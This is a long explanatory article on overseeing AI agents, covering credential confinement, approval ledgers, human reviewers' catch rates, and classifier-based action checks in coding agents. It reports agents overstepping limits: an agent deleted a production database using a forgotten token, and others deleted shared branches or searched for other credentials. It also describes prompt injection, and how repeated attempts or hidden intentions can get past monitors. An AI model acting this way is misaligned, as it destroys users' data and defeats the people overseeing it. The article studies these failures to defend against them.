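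Crane's project had written rules against destructive commands, which the model received in its instructions. When Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, the model listed the rules it had broken. The list is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, since the model wrote it only when asked. But the case shows that an instruction in a prompt doesn't prevent an action the agent has the means to carry out.

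Chen and colleagues use the deletion as an example of a workflow bug, but it is a poor example because Cursor's agent was flexible and had no fixed graph to check. Even if PocketOS had built a deletion workflow with a pause on every path, the agent could have ignored it and sent its command directly to Railway, using a token from a forgotten file that no diagram of the workflow would show.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, describes two ways to delete a volume on Railway. People normally used the website, which gave them 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

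Crane and Railway disagree about how narrowly Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane writes that they couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project and environment, but he admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The ordinary tokens he lists cover different amounts of an account but allow the same operations. So even a token limited to the production environment, which a company might need for changing its live domains, could presumably have deleted the production volume.

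### Who holds the credential

Before agents, the person who approved an action usually also had the authority to carry it out. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the example of a GitHub merge, where the person who approved the change was typically logged in with the credential that merged it. Now an agent's program may hold that credential while the reviewer reads the change somewhere else. If the program calls GitHub directly, the merge goes through without the reviewer's approval.

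Their remedy is *credential confinement*. Only one small program, the *commit adapter*, holds the credential for the irreversible action, and it checks for a valid approval before it acts. In the refund workflow, node 5 would send a request to a separate payment service. Only that service, not the programs that run the language model, would have the key to the payment provider. If all five nodes instead run in one program with the key in its settings, a model that can run code may be able to read the key and pay a refund from node 3.

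Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest three ways to confine a credential, which a company can combine:

- *Short-lived tokens.* The system creates a token for one action on one specific piece of content, and only the adapter receives it.
- *Network restrictions.* The agent's machine can't connect to the payment provider. Requests have to go through a server that checks the approval first.
- *Sandboxing.* The operating system keeps the credential out of reach of the agent's tools, which can only ask the adapter to act.

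A network restriction also stops an agent from using tokens that people have forgotten about. With one in place at PocketOS, the agent could have found the domain token but would still have failed to reach Railway. The restriction would also have blocked legitimate commands to Railway until someone built an approved route for them.

Confinement is hardest for the agents that developers use every day. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code restrict access to files and the network, but usually run commands with the user's own credentials within reach. *Guarded Commits* assumes that this problem has been solved, and its guarantee fails otherwise. A team can start by listing every credential that the agent's process can read and what each one allows, which may be more than the team expects, as it was with the token that PocketOS thought could only change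 domains.

### Approvals that no longer fit

Even with the credential locked away, the adapter can carry out an action nobody approved. Suppose the developer adds a node 6 to the refund workflow, where a model corrects the details of a failed payment and sends it back to node 5. Every path still goes through node 4, so the graph passes the deletion test. But if node 6 changes the amount from 80 to 180 dollars, the shop pays 180 dollars although the approval was for 80.

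*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three products in use. In five of them, an approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the action went beyond what the approval covered. A check that only looks for changes would miss those 12, so the adapter has to compare the action with what the reviewer agreed to. The advisories can't show how often either fault occurs, because they include only cases that somebody found and reported.

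A payment can also go through after its approval has been withdrawn. If the payment service checks the approval at 10:00:00 and pays at 10:00:02, a manager who withdraws the approval at 10:00:01 is too late to stop the payment. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proposes *commit-time authorization*, which requires a complete and current justification for the exact action at the moment it takes effect. This is difficult when one system stores the approvals and another moves the money. In that case, the approval system issues a reservation that expires, can be used only once and covers only that action, and the payment system uses it up in the same step as the payment.

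An action can still go ahead when one justification for it is outdated, if another is sufficient. For example, if two managers have each validly approved a refund and one withdraws, the other's approval can still be enough.

### Four checks before the action

*Guarded Commits* combines most of these ideas in a single design. When a reviewer decides, the system adds a record to a *ledger*, a list that programs can extend but not alter. The record contains:

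- the decision, with the reviewer's identity and authority
- the evidence that the reviewer saw, and the version of the screen that displayed it
- the version of the company's approval policy, and the time
- a *hash* of the approved content, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does

An ordinary log entry such as "Alice approved" has none of this detail, so a program can't use it to decide whether a particular payment may go ahead. Before acting, the adapter compares the record with the pending action and requires four conditions:

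| Condition | What the adapter checks | What it would stop in the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Path coverage | The run followed a permitted path and got an answer at a pause that counts for that path | A new-account refund that only an ordinary employee approved |
| Same policy and ledger state | The decision used the policy version and earlier records that the system fixed at the start | A decision made under a different version of the refund rules |
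| Same content | The content matches the hash in the record | A payment of 180 dollars after an approval for 80 |
| Valid reuse or automation | Any decision taken from an earlier case or a rule meets that rule's requirements | An old approval applied to a different claim |

The workflow software, never the model, records the model's path, or the checking program reconstructs it from signed records of each step. If the reviewer edits the proposal, the record stores hashes of the original, the change and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result. The adapter also uses each decision only once per transaction. If the payment provider fails after the system has saved the record, the adapter retries with an idempotency key derived from that record.

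The second condition could cause trouble after a long wait. The system fixes the policy version when a transaction starts, and the adapter checks the decision against that version. Suppose a claim arrives on Friday, the shop tightens its refund policy on Saturday, and an employee approves the claim on Monday. The approval seems to satisfy the condition, although it may break the new policy. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* counts it as a failure when an approval remains valid after the policy becomes stricter. A shop could avoid this by starting a new transaction if the policy has changed by the time the employee answers. This would take a little longer, but the employee would see the current rules.

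The design also allows only one decision-maker per pause, so it would have to be extended to meet the EU's two-person rule for biometric identification. The adapter can confirm that an authorised person approved this payment, but not that the decision was right.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the records on 271,035 past cases from three public collections, covering code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases where the collection included the final content, replaying the stored record reproduced the content's hash. This shows that the records preserve content accurately, but the researchers didn't test whether an agent could get past the adapter. The collections also had no data on reviewers' authority, so the researchers had to invent it. They didn't compare the design with any deployed approval system, so we don't know whether it would catch more unauthorised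 actions than GitHub's existing approval settings.

### Reusing earlier decisions

A workflow could reuse a reviewer's earlier decision on an identical case. *Guarded Commits* allows this if the policy version is the same, the two cases match exactly after software removes irrelevant differences such as line endings, and the earlier reviewer still has the necessary authority. The system then writes a new record for the current case that points to the original decision. A reused decision can't be the source for another, so each new record points directly to a person's decision or an approved rule.

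Bindschaedler and colleagues worked through the past cases in order and counted how many reviews this would have avoided. They also counted how often the reused decision differed from what the person in the later case had actually decided. The last column divides the second figure by the first:

| Cases | Number | Reviews avoided | Disagreement, all cases | Disagreement, avoided reviews only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
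| Code reviews | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | About 4% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | About 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | About 38% |

The overall rates look better than they should because they include the cases that a person still decided, where disagreement is impossible. Nearly a third of the translation decisions that the system reused differed from the translator's own.

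The choice of what to compare probably explains part of this. For code, the system compared the full change and the test results, so matches were rare and mostly reliable. For translations, it compared the original text and the language pair but not the draft translation. For writing suggestions, it compared the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggested words, so two different suggestions could count as the same case. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that reuse is safe only if the comparison includes everything that matters to the decision or a separate check covers what it leaves out. A shop that compared refund claims only by product and price would approve a false claim because an honest customer had once returned the same shoes.

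A reviewer can disagree with output that contains no error. A translator who polishes an acceptable sentence counts as disagreeing, and two competent writers can want different words. The figures measure how well the system predicts the next reviewer's decision, but not how much harm the difference would do.

The researchers also tested rules that skip review for whole classes of cases, like the standing approvals that AWS allows for routine actions. The code rule let documentation changes skip review. Together with reuse, it avoided 8.5 per cent of code reviews, with disagreement in about 1 per cent of those cases. The translation rule failed badly. It skipped review for short passages from subject areas considered low-risk if the draft used the approved terms and had the right structure.

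Adding this rule to the reuse of decisions avoided another 8.21 per cent of reviews but added 5.20 points of disagreement. People had therefore changed 63 per cent (5.20 / 8.21) of the passages that the rule would have published unreviewed, or about 12,300 of some 19,400.

Bindschaedler and colleagues ran a keyword search on all 25,004 disagreements from reuse and the rule combined, and could explain only 3,444. In most of those, translators appeared to have smoothed awkward phrasing or moved parts of a sentence, which the rule's checks on terms, length and structure couldn't detect. The researchers didn't verify the search by hand, and they offer the categories only as examples.

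Because every record lists the rule or earlier decision behind it, they could trace the extra disagreement to this one rule. To benefit from that, a company has to keep randomly checking the cases the rule lets through. It also needs a way to switch the rule off quickly, because readers may have seen published translations before anyone notices the pattern.

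## Do people catch mistakes at the pause?

A commit adapter can confirm that an authorised employee approved a refund, but not that the employee read the claim. In a large experiment with a coding agent, people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. In a smaller experiment with fewer and more plainly worded requests, participants stopped about 60 per cent of unwanted actions.

### The study with 1,053 testers

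Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 the company began replacing these requests, on its individual and team plans, with an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that supported the decision:

1. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment built for the purpose.
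2. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour.
3. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.
4. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved, and Anthropic compared the answer with the classifier's verdict on the same command.

The company reports the totals and the two kinds of disagreement. The other cells follow by subtraction:

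| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 per cent. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, although six cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

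This kind of review adds little under the cost rule. If 2 per cent of an agent's actions are dangerous, a person behind the classifier stops about one dangerous action per 8,800 actions. Even a click that costs 10 cents is therefore worthwhile only if a dangerous action loses more than about 880 dollars. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer than 2 per cent in ordinary coding, which would raise the break-even loss.

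People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, calls this *approval fatigue*, meaning that people who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The company doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

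Fatigue can't be the main explanation, because the testers already missed 83 per cent early in a session, when they were fresh. Many of them had presumably learned before the study that permission prompts are nearly always harmless.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a decision to justify. The post's most important omission is how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic does report that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a blocked action, but not how many of those blocks were mistakes.

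The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted. That may have made them careless, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The study doesn't show which effect was stronger.

The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe. But he points out that the classifier still let 11 per cent of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

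The study's biggest limitation for planned pauses is the type of request it tested. The testers saw many small prompts about commands during another task. A developer in that position wants to finish the task, and every refusal delays it. The employee at node 4 of the refund workflow sees one kind of decision, with the order beside it, and has the job of checking it. The study doesn't measure how well that employee catches mistakes. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

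### What users approve in their own work

Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Plans come up less often and commit the user to more, so the gap is consistent with the idea that people examine rare, large decisions more carefully.

The difference in approval rates doesn't prove that people pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts, because the two kinds of request differ in other ways. Most permission prompts concern routine commands, and if 97 per cent of them are harmless, then approving 97 per cent may be right. Plans leave more to disagree about, and rejecting one is an ordinary way to ask for a different approach. A user who rejects a plan because it is too elaborate hasn't necessarily caught a mistake. To test whether attention explains the difference, someone would have to plant the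 same error in both kinds of request.

Many Claude Code users have arranged to skip reviews. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have either switched permission checks off at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some manually approved and others run in auto mode. All had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

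This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may have preferred manual approval, which would make that mode look worse than it is. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode could have a lower percentage but more cases of serious harm. As an invented example, suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Manual mode would then have 63 cases of serious harm and auto mode 72. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

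### A better result for people

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an independent experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant described 18 proposed actions in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were *overreach*, actions nobody had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

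Yan compared three ways of dividing the decisions:

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts that people approved | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model clears some actions, the person decides the rest | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The person's own rules (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The first group did far better than Anthropic's testers while still completing 94 per cent of the required actions. It probably helped that the descriptions were plain, that the session had only 18 prompts, and that more than a third of the proposals were unwanted, which made refusing a normal part of the task. Not all the overreach was a clear mistake. Most people in the group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68 per cent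 of the overreach.

The second row measures people as well as the model. The model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with only three of the 11 required ones. If the system had refused everything the model passed on, it would have blocked all the overreach, but also three useful actions. Instead it asked people, who approved nearly half. This was one fixed set of 18 decisions, so it can't establish the model's error rate, but it shows how a good warning can lose its value when the person who receives it approves the action anyway.

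In the third group, participants could have settled most questions beforehand, yet they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. People personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Yan can't say why the third group approved more than the other groups, because its participants only saw actions that their own rules had sent to them, and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment to a group. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so reviewers' confidence isn't evidence that they are catching mistakes.

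The simulated day involved no real money or messages, but a survey of working developers suggests that people review actions unevenly in real projects too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among everyone else, a difference that was not statistically significant.

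Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, so the results can't show that awareness makes people careless. They do suggest that warning developers about the dangers would be a poor way to get them to review more closely.

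### Automation bias and the case against routine approval

Approval fatigue builds up over many requests, but *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect the first one. This bias existed long before AI agents. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times, mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers. It also cites a Volvo Cars experiment in which almost 30 per cent of people let a partly self-driving car crash into an object on the road. Most people did intervene, but the danger was physical and in plain view. Someone approving an agent's refund may have no such warning, because a wrong refund looks much like a right one.

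In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review this research and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". The more an agent does, the less its supervisor practises the task, follows the details or looks for contrary evidence. When the agent fails, the supervisor has to take over a situation that the automation has made unfamiliar. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

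They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to write smooth summaries. Its proposals could then become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

The paper is a position paper with no new experiment. Anthropic's figures support its claim that attention fades within a session well. The evidence that supervising agents causes lasting loss of skill is weaker, because some of the studies cited concern other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This is a fair description of a coding agent, but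 it applies less to a refund workflow, where the plan never changes and each claim is independent of the others.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who have to approve agents' actions repeatedly start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He compares them with hospital staff who rush to every alarm on their first day and stop responding after enough false ones. The staff stop because they have learned that the alarm usually means nothing, not because they are tired, so rest won't solve the problem.

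Brandwine would still use human approval, but "judiciously", where a company absolutely needs it, and not at high speed. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, his alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, the logs record on whose behalf it acted, and the person who deployed it answers for any outage it causes. This gives people a reason to limit what their agents can do, but it doesn't help recover a database that an agent has deleted.

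Amazon itself also uses approvals. The Decoder reports that in March 2026, after incidents that an internal briefing linked partly to AI-assisted changes, the company began requiring senior engineers to sign off on all such changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The two positions are compatible as long as the senior engineers get a modest number of changes and can read the code. If they have to review every small edit, Brandwine's description will soon apply to them too.

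### Reviewer load and its cost

Suppose the refund shop receives 300 claims a day and has one employee with five hours for reviews. Comparing a claim properly with the order takes four minutes, so the employee can check

300 minutes / 4 minutes = 75 claims.

Reviewing all 300 claims with the same care would take four employees, but one person could clear the queue by going faster. Participants in Yan's first group spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. At that pace, one employee would finish all 300 claims in 40 minutes, and a manager who looked only at the length of the queue would see no problem.

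If 2 per cent of the claims are wrong, there are six bad ones a day. The catch rates below are the low and high ones used earlier in the cost rule, and the 75 claims are a random selection:

| Method | Wrong claims among those reviewed | Catch rate | Wrong claims stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 claims, quickly | 6 | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| 75 claims, carefully | 1.5 | 90% | 1.35 |

Careful review of a quarter of the claims stops more errors, provided it catches more than about 54 per cent of the errors in those claims. Choosing the 75 largest claims would also protect more money. The rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured refund clerks at both speeds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the same problem for coding agents and concludes that one reviewer can't serve many agents, but it used language models as reviewers, so it has no human data either.

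The claim quoted in Pan's letter, that oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of a banking agent's variable costs, comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. McKinsey bases the figure on its own analysis and gives no sample or method. The figure excludes fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. For customer onboarding, McKinsey forecasts that risk and other experts would review 10 to 20 per cent of runs.

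The article's other figures suggest that one review costs roughly 7 to 15 dollars. Onboarding 2,500 customers a year with a conversational agent costs 10,000 to 15,000 dollars, and onboarding twice as many costs 15,000 to 20,000, so each additional customer costs about 2 dollars. The estimate assumes that 70 to 75 per cent of that pays for oversight and that people review 10 to 20 per cent of the runs. It combines figures that McKinsey gives for slightly different tasks, but it suggests that the 6 dollars in the cost rule was, if anything, low.

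Reviews can make up a large share of the variable cost without being wasteful. In another example, McKinsey estimates that the full cost of opening a bank account could fall from $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four human teams overseeing the agents.

### What might make reviewers better

The drop from 17 to 5 per cent supports sending fewer requests in long sessions. But in Yan's study, participants who got 10 prompts instead of 18 blocked no more overreach, even though seven of the 10 deserved a refusal. With so few prompts, fatigue had little time to develop. Reviewers with a shorter queue have more time, but they also need a reason to use it and a way to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

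Better evidence should help people catch mistakes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. The link could reflect temperament, since careful people may both inspect code and scrutinize these actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing an action's consequences and whether the user can reverse it. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so software shouldn't treat 50 quick approvals as permission to stop asking.

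More explanation from the model is riskier because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. At node 4, the employee should see the customer's message and the order record first, with the model's justification below. All of Yan's participants had clear descriptions of each action. Even so, the group that decided every action itself, which approved the least overreach, let 40 per cent of it through. Showing the original request next to the proposed action might have made the mismatch more obvious, but the experiment didn't test this.

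Asking for reasons before approval goes further. Mitchell and colleagues describe a *pre-commitment*, in which reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. The refund employee would read the claim, enter an amount, and only then see the model's figure of 80 dollars. A milder version has reviewers state what assumption their approval rests on. Both make it harder to approve without thinking, and pre-commitment also keeps the model's figure from influencing the employee's. Pre-commitment takes longer because the employee does most of the work again, so a shop could reserve it for its largest refunds. People may also dislike these requests. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that let them rely on the machine too much, and reviewers who must type a reason may soon enter "looks fine" out of habit.

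Few companies know their reviewers' catch rate. A company can measure it by planting test proposals with known errors and counting how many the reviewers stop. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind, and it shows that approving a planted item must have no real effect. In the refund shop, a planted claim needs a dummy payment service behind it so that approving the claim sends no money.

Measuring a catch rate near 90 per cent to within about 6 points takes around 100 planted cases. At one per working day, that is nearly five months, so a small shop should pool the results of all its reviewers. Finding planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making refusals less rare, though none of the experiments on agents described here tested this. Mitchell and colleagues would use missed cases to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace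 surveillance, and that managers may turn it into a performance score. Reviewers who expect that have an incentive to hunt for planted cases instead of real errors.

The time reviewers spend on each decision is an easier warning sign to track. If they spend less time while approving at the same rate, or spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, they have probably stopped reading.

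None of this works if reviewers are penalized for saying no. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies choose reviewers who don't benefit from the approval and drop output targets that punish scrutiny. An employee who must clear 300 claims a day has no real authority to reject a doubtful one if each rejection takes ten minutes to justify and an approval takes one click. Enforced breaks and shared shifts help with tiredness. Regular practice without the agent helps preserve skill, which is why airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time.

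Without that time and authority, a pause may mainly determine who gets the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone" because, as The Straits Times explains, the person absorbs the impact when the whole system fails, like the front of a car in a crash. A log showing that an employee approved a wrong payment should therefore also include how many requests that employee had that day and how long they spent on each.

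## What replaces pause nodes when decision points cannot be listed in advance?

A pause node only works at a step whose place in the graph is known in advance, and a coding agent's dangerous steps have no fixed place. If a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, it might read three files, run the test, discover that a database lacks a column, and decide to change the database. The developer couldn't have put a pause before that change, because nobody knew the column was missing until the agent was halfway through.

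### Why a list of dangerous steps falls short

Drawing a flexible agent as a graph doesn't help with placing pauses. The graph has one node that calls the model and another that runs the model's tool calls, with edges in both directions. Every action goes through the second node, whether it opens a file or deletes one. A pause there would pass the deletion test, but it would also stop the agent hundreds of times a day.

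Pausing at particular tools works if each tool does one thing, such as issuing refunds. But coding agents usually have a *shell*, which runs any command a person could type, so the same tool can list a folder or erase a database. The shell can also do the work of more specific tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 coding tasks. Without its file-editing tools, the model edited files through the shell instead, and the number of tasks it solved changed by at most one. A pause attached only to the editing tools would have missed those edits.

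Lists of forbidden commands have a similar weakness. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined whether Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce the security rules that developers write in its file of standing instructions. A classifier found a matching control for 16.6 per cent of the rules, but human annotators who checked a sample agreed with only about 35 per cent of its matches. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which a rule about the wording of a command can't test.

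Developers of flexible agents therefore rely on other safeguards, usually several at once.

### Checking every action

An *action check* tests each tool call just before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example. In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, a tool call could go through three tiers:

1. *Safe tools and the user's own rules.* Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do commands that the user has already allowed, although auto mode suspends very broad permissions such as "any Python script".
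2. *Edits inside the project.* These also run at once, because the developer can inspect and undo them later with version control.
3. *Everything else.* A classifier, which is a second language model, judges shell commands, web requests, files outside the project and calls to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model reasons about the action before making a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only when there is some sign of danger.

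The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and the results because a web page or file may contain text written to hijack a model. The classifier did worse when Anthropic included both. When Anthropic also left out the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Without tool results, however, the classifier can't tell whether an agent cancelling "job abc123" found that ID in a query or made it up.

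The check is meant to catch actions like these three from Anthropic's internal incident log. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", it tried to delete branches on the shared server. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. A third agent got a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. All three agents were trying to finish a task, without malice, but went further than the user had agreed to.

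An agent can also hand part of its work to another agent. The second agent gets its instructions from the first, so a check that looked only at the second agent might treat every action as something the user had requested. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions before the handover and the work when it comes back.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic published these results for the March version:

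| Test | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by its employees | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Let the action through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Let the action through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session with 200 tool calls, the first stage alone would cause about 17 false alarms, and both stages together fewer than one. But the second stage allows some actions that the first rightly blocked, so the share of overreaching actions that the system misses rises from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

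The 17 per cent figure is rough. Anthropic doesn't give the count, but it would be about 9 of 52, which is compatible with a true rate of 9 to 30 per cent (a 95 per cent interval). The 52 actions were also ones that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. The test therefore leaves out any dangerous actions that looked too ordinary for anyone to notice, and the classifier may well miss those more often.

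Even a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. That many false alarms would be impractical if each block ended the run, but the agent instead receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. Most false alarms therefore lead to one more attempt.

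According to Anthropic, when the classifier let a dangerous action through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a *pull request*, or proposed change to a shared program) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that fixed this without doing more harm elsewhere. Even so, in the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

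The classifier has since improved, at least against deliberate attacks. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to add artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks, which makes it less likely that the company had only fixed the examples it was shown. Anthropic hasn't published a new figure for the ordinary overreach in the 52 cases.

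Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile text in web pages and tool results could take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the action check works, because attacks on Anthropic's recent models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time even with permission checks switched off. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with OpenAI's own action check.

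### An action check at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's check, Auto-review, covers fewer actions. Its coding agent, Codex, works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which the operating system limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Only an action that needs to leave the sandbox goes to a second model for review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

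| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 actions that needed to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone. The reviewing model refused 90.3 per cent of artificial overreaching actions. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 83 per cent, which came from a different test that used real cases.

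The sandbox provides much of the protection in this design, since a mistake inside it can usually damage only what is there. However, Auto-review does not check actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there, or make a harmful request that seems harmless.

Action checks sometimes fail to return a verdict. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested several checking models, and one of them, PolicyGuard, gave invalid output for 67 of 160 cases. The system running the check should treat such a failure as a refusal, as Claude Code does when the server that reviews its actions gives no verdict.

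### When refusals stop the run

If an agent keeps trying dangerous actions, the classifier may eventually allow one. Auto mode therefore stops the model and returns control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

The rule reduces the danger but can't remove it. If the classifier misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, it has a 57 per cent chance (0.83³) of refusing three dangerous attempts in a row and a 43 per cent chance of letting at least one through. In practice the mistakes are probably not independent, since a classifier that catches one attempt to delete a database will tend to catch the next. But an agent that tries a different method after each refusal makes its attempts less alike.

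The limit of 20 can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would reach 20 false alarms after about 5,000 tool calls, which is possible in a very long session. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for its action check, describes a "rejection circuit breaker" that avoids this problem. It ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, so old refusals stop counting.

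The current documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, still gives the limits as 3 and 20, and users can't change them. When an interactive session reaches a limit, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached a limit. Now, if the run has no way to ask anyone, Claude Code blocks the action and the agent keeps working. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long overnight job, but the rule no longer stops a persistent agent when nobody is watching. A team that wants the old behaviour has to add its own limit outside the agent.

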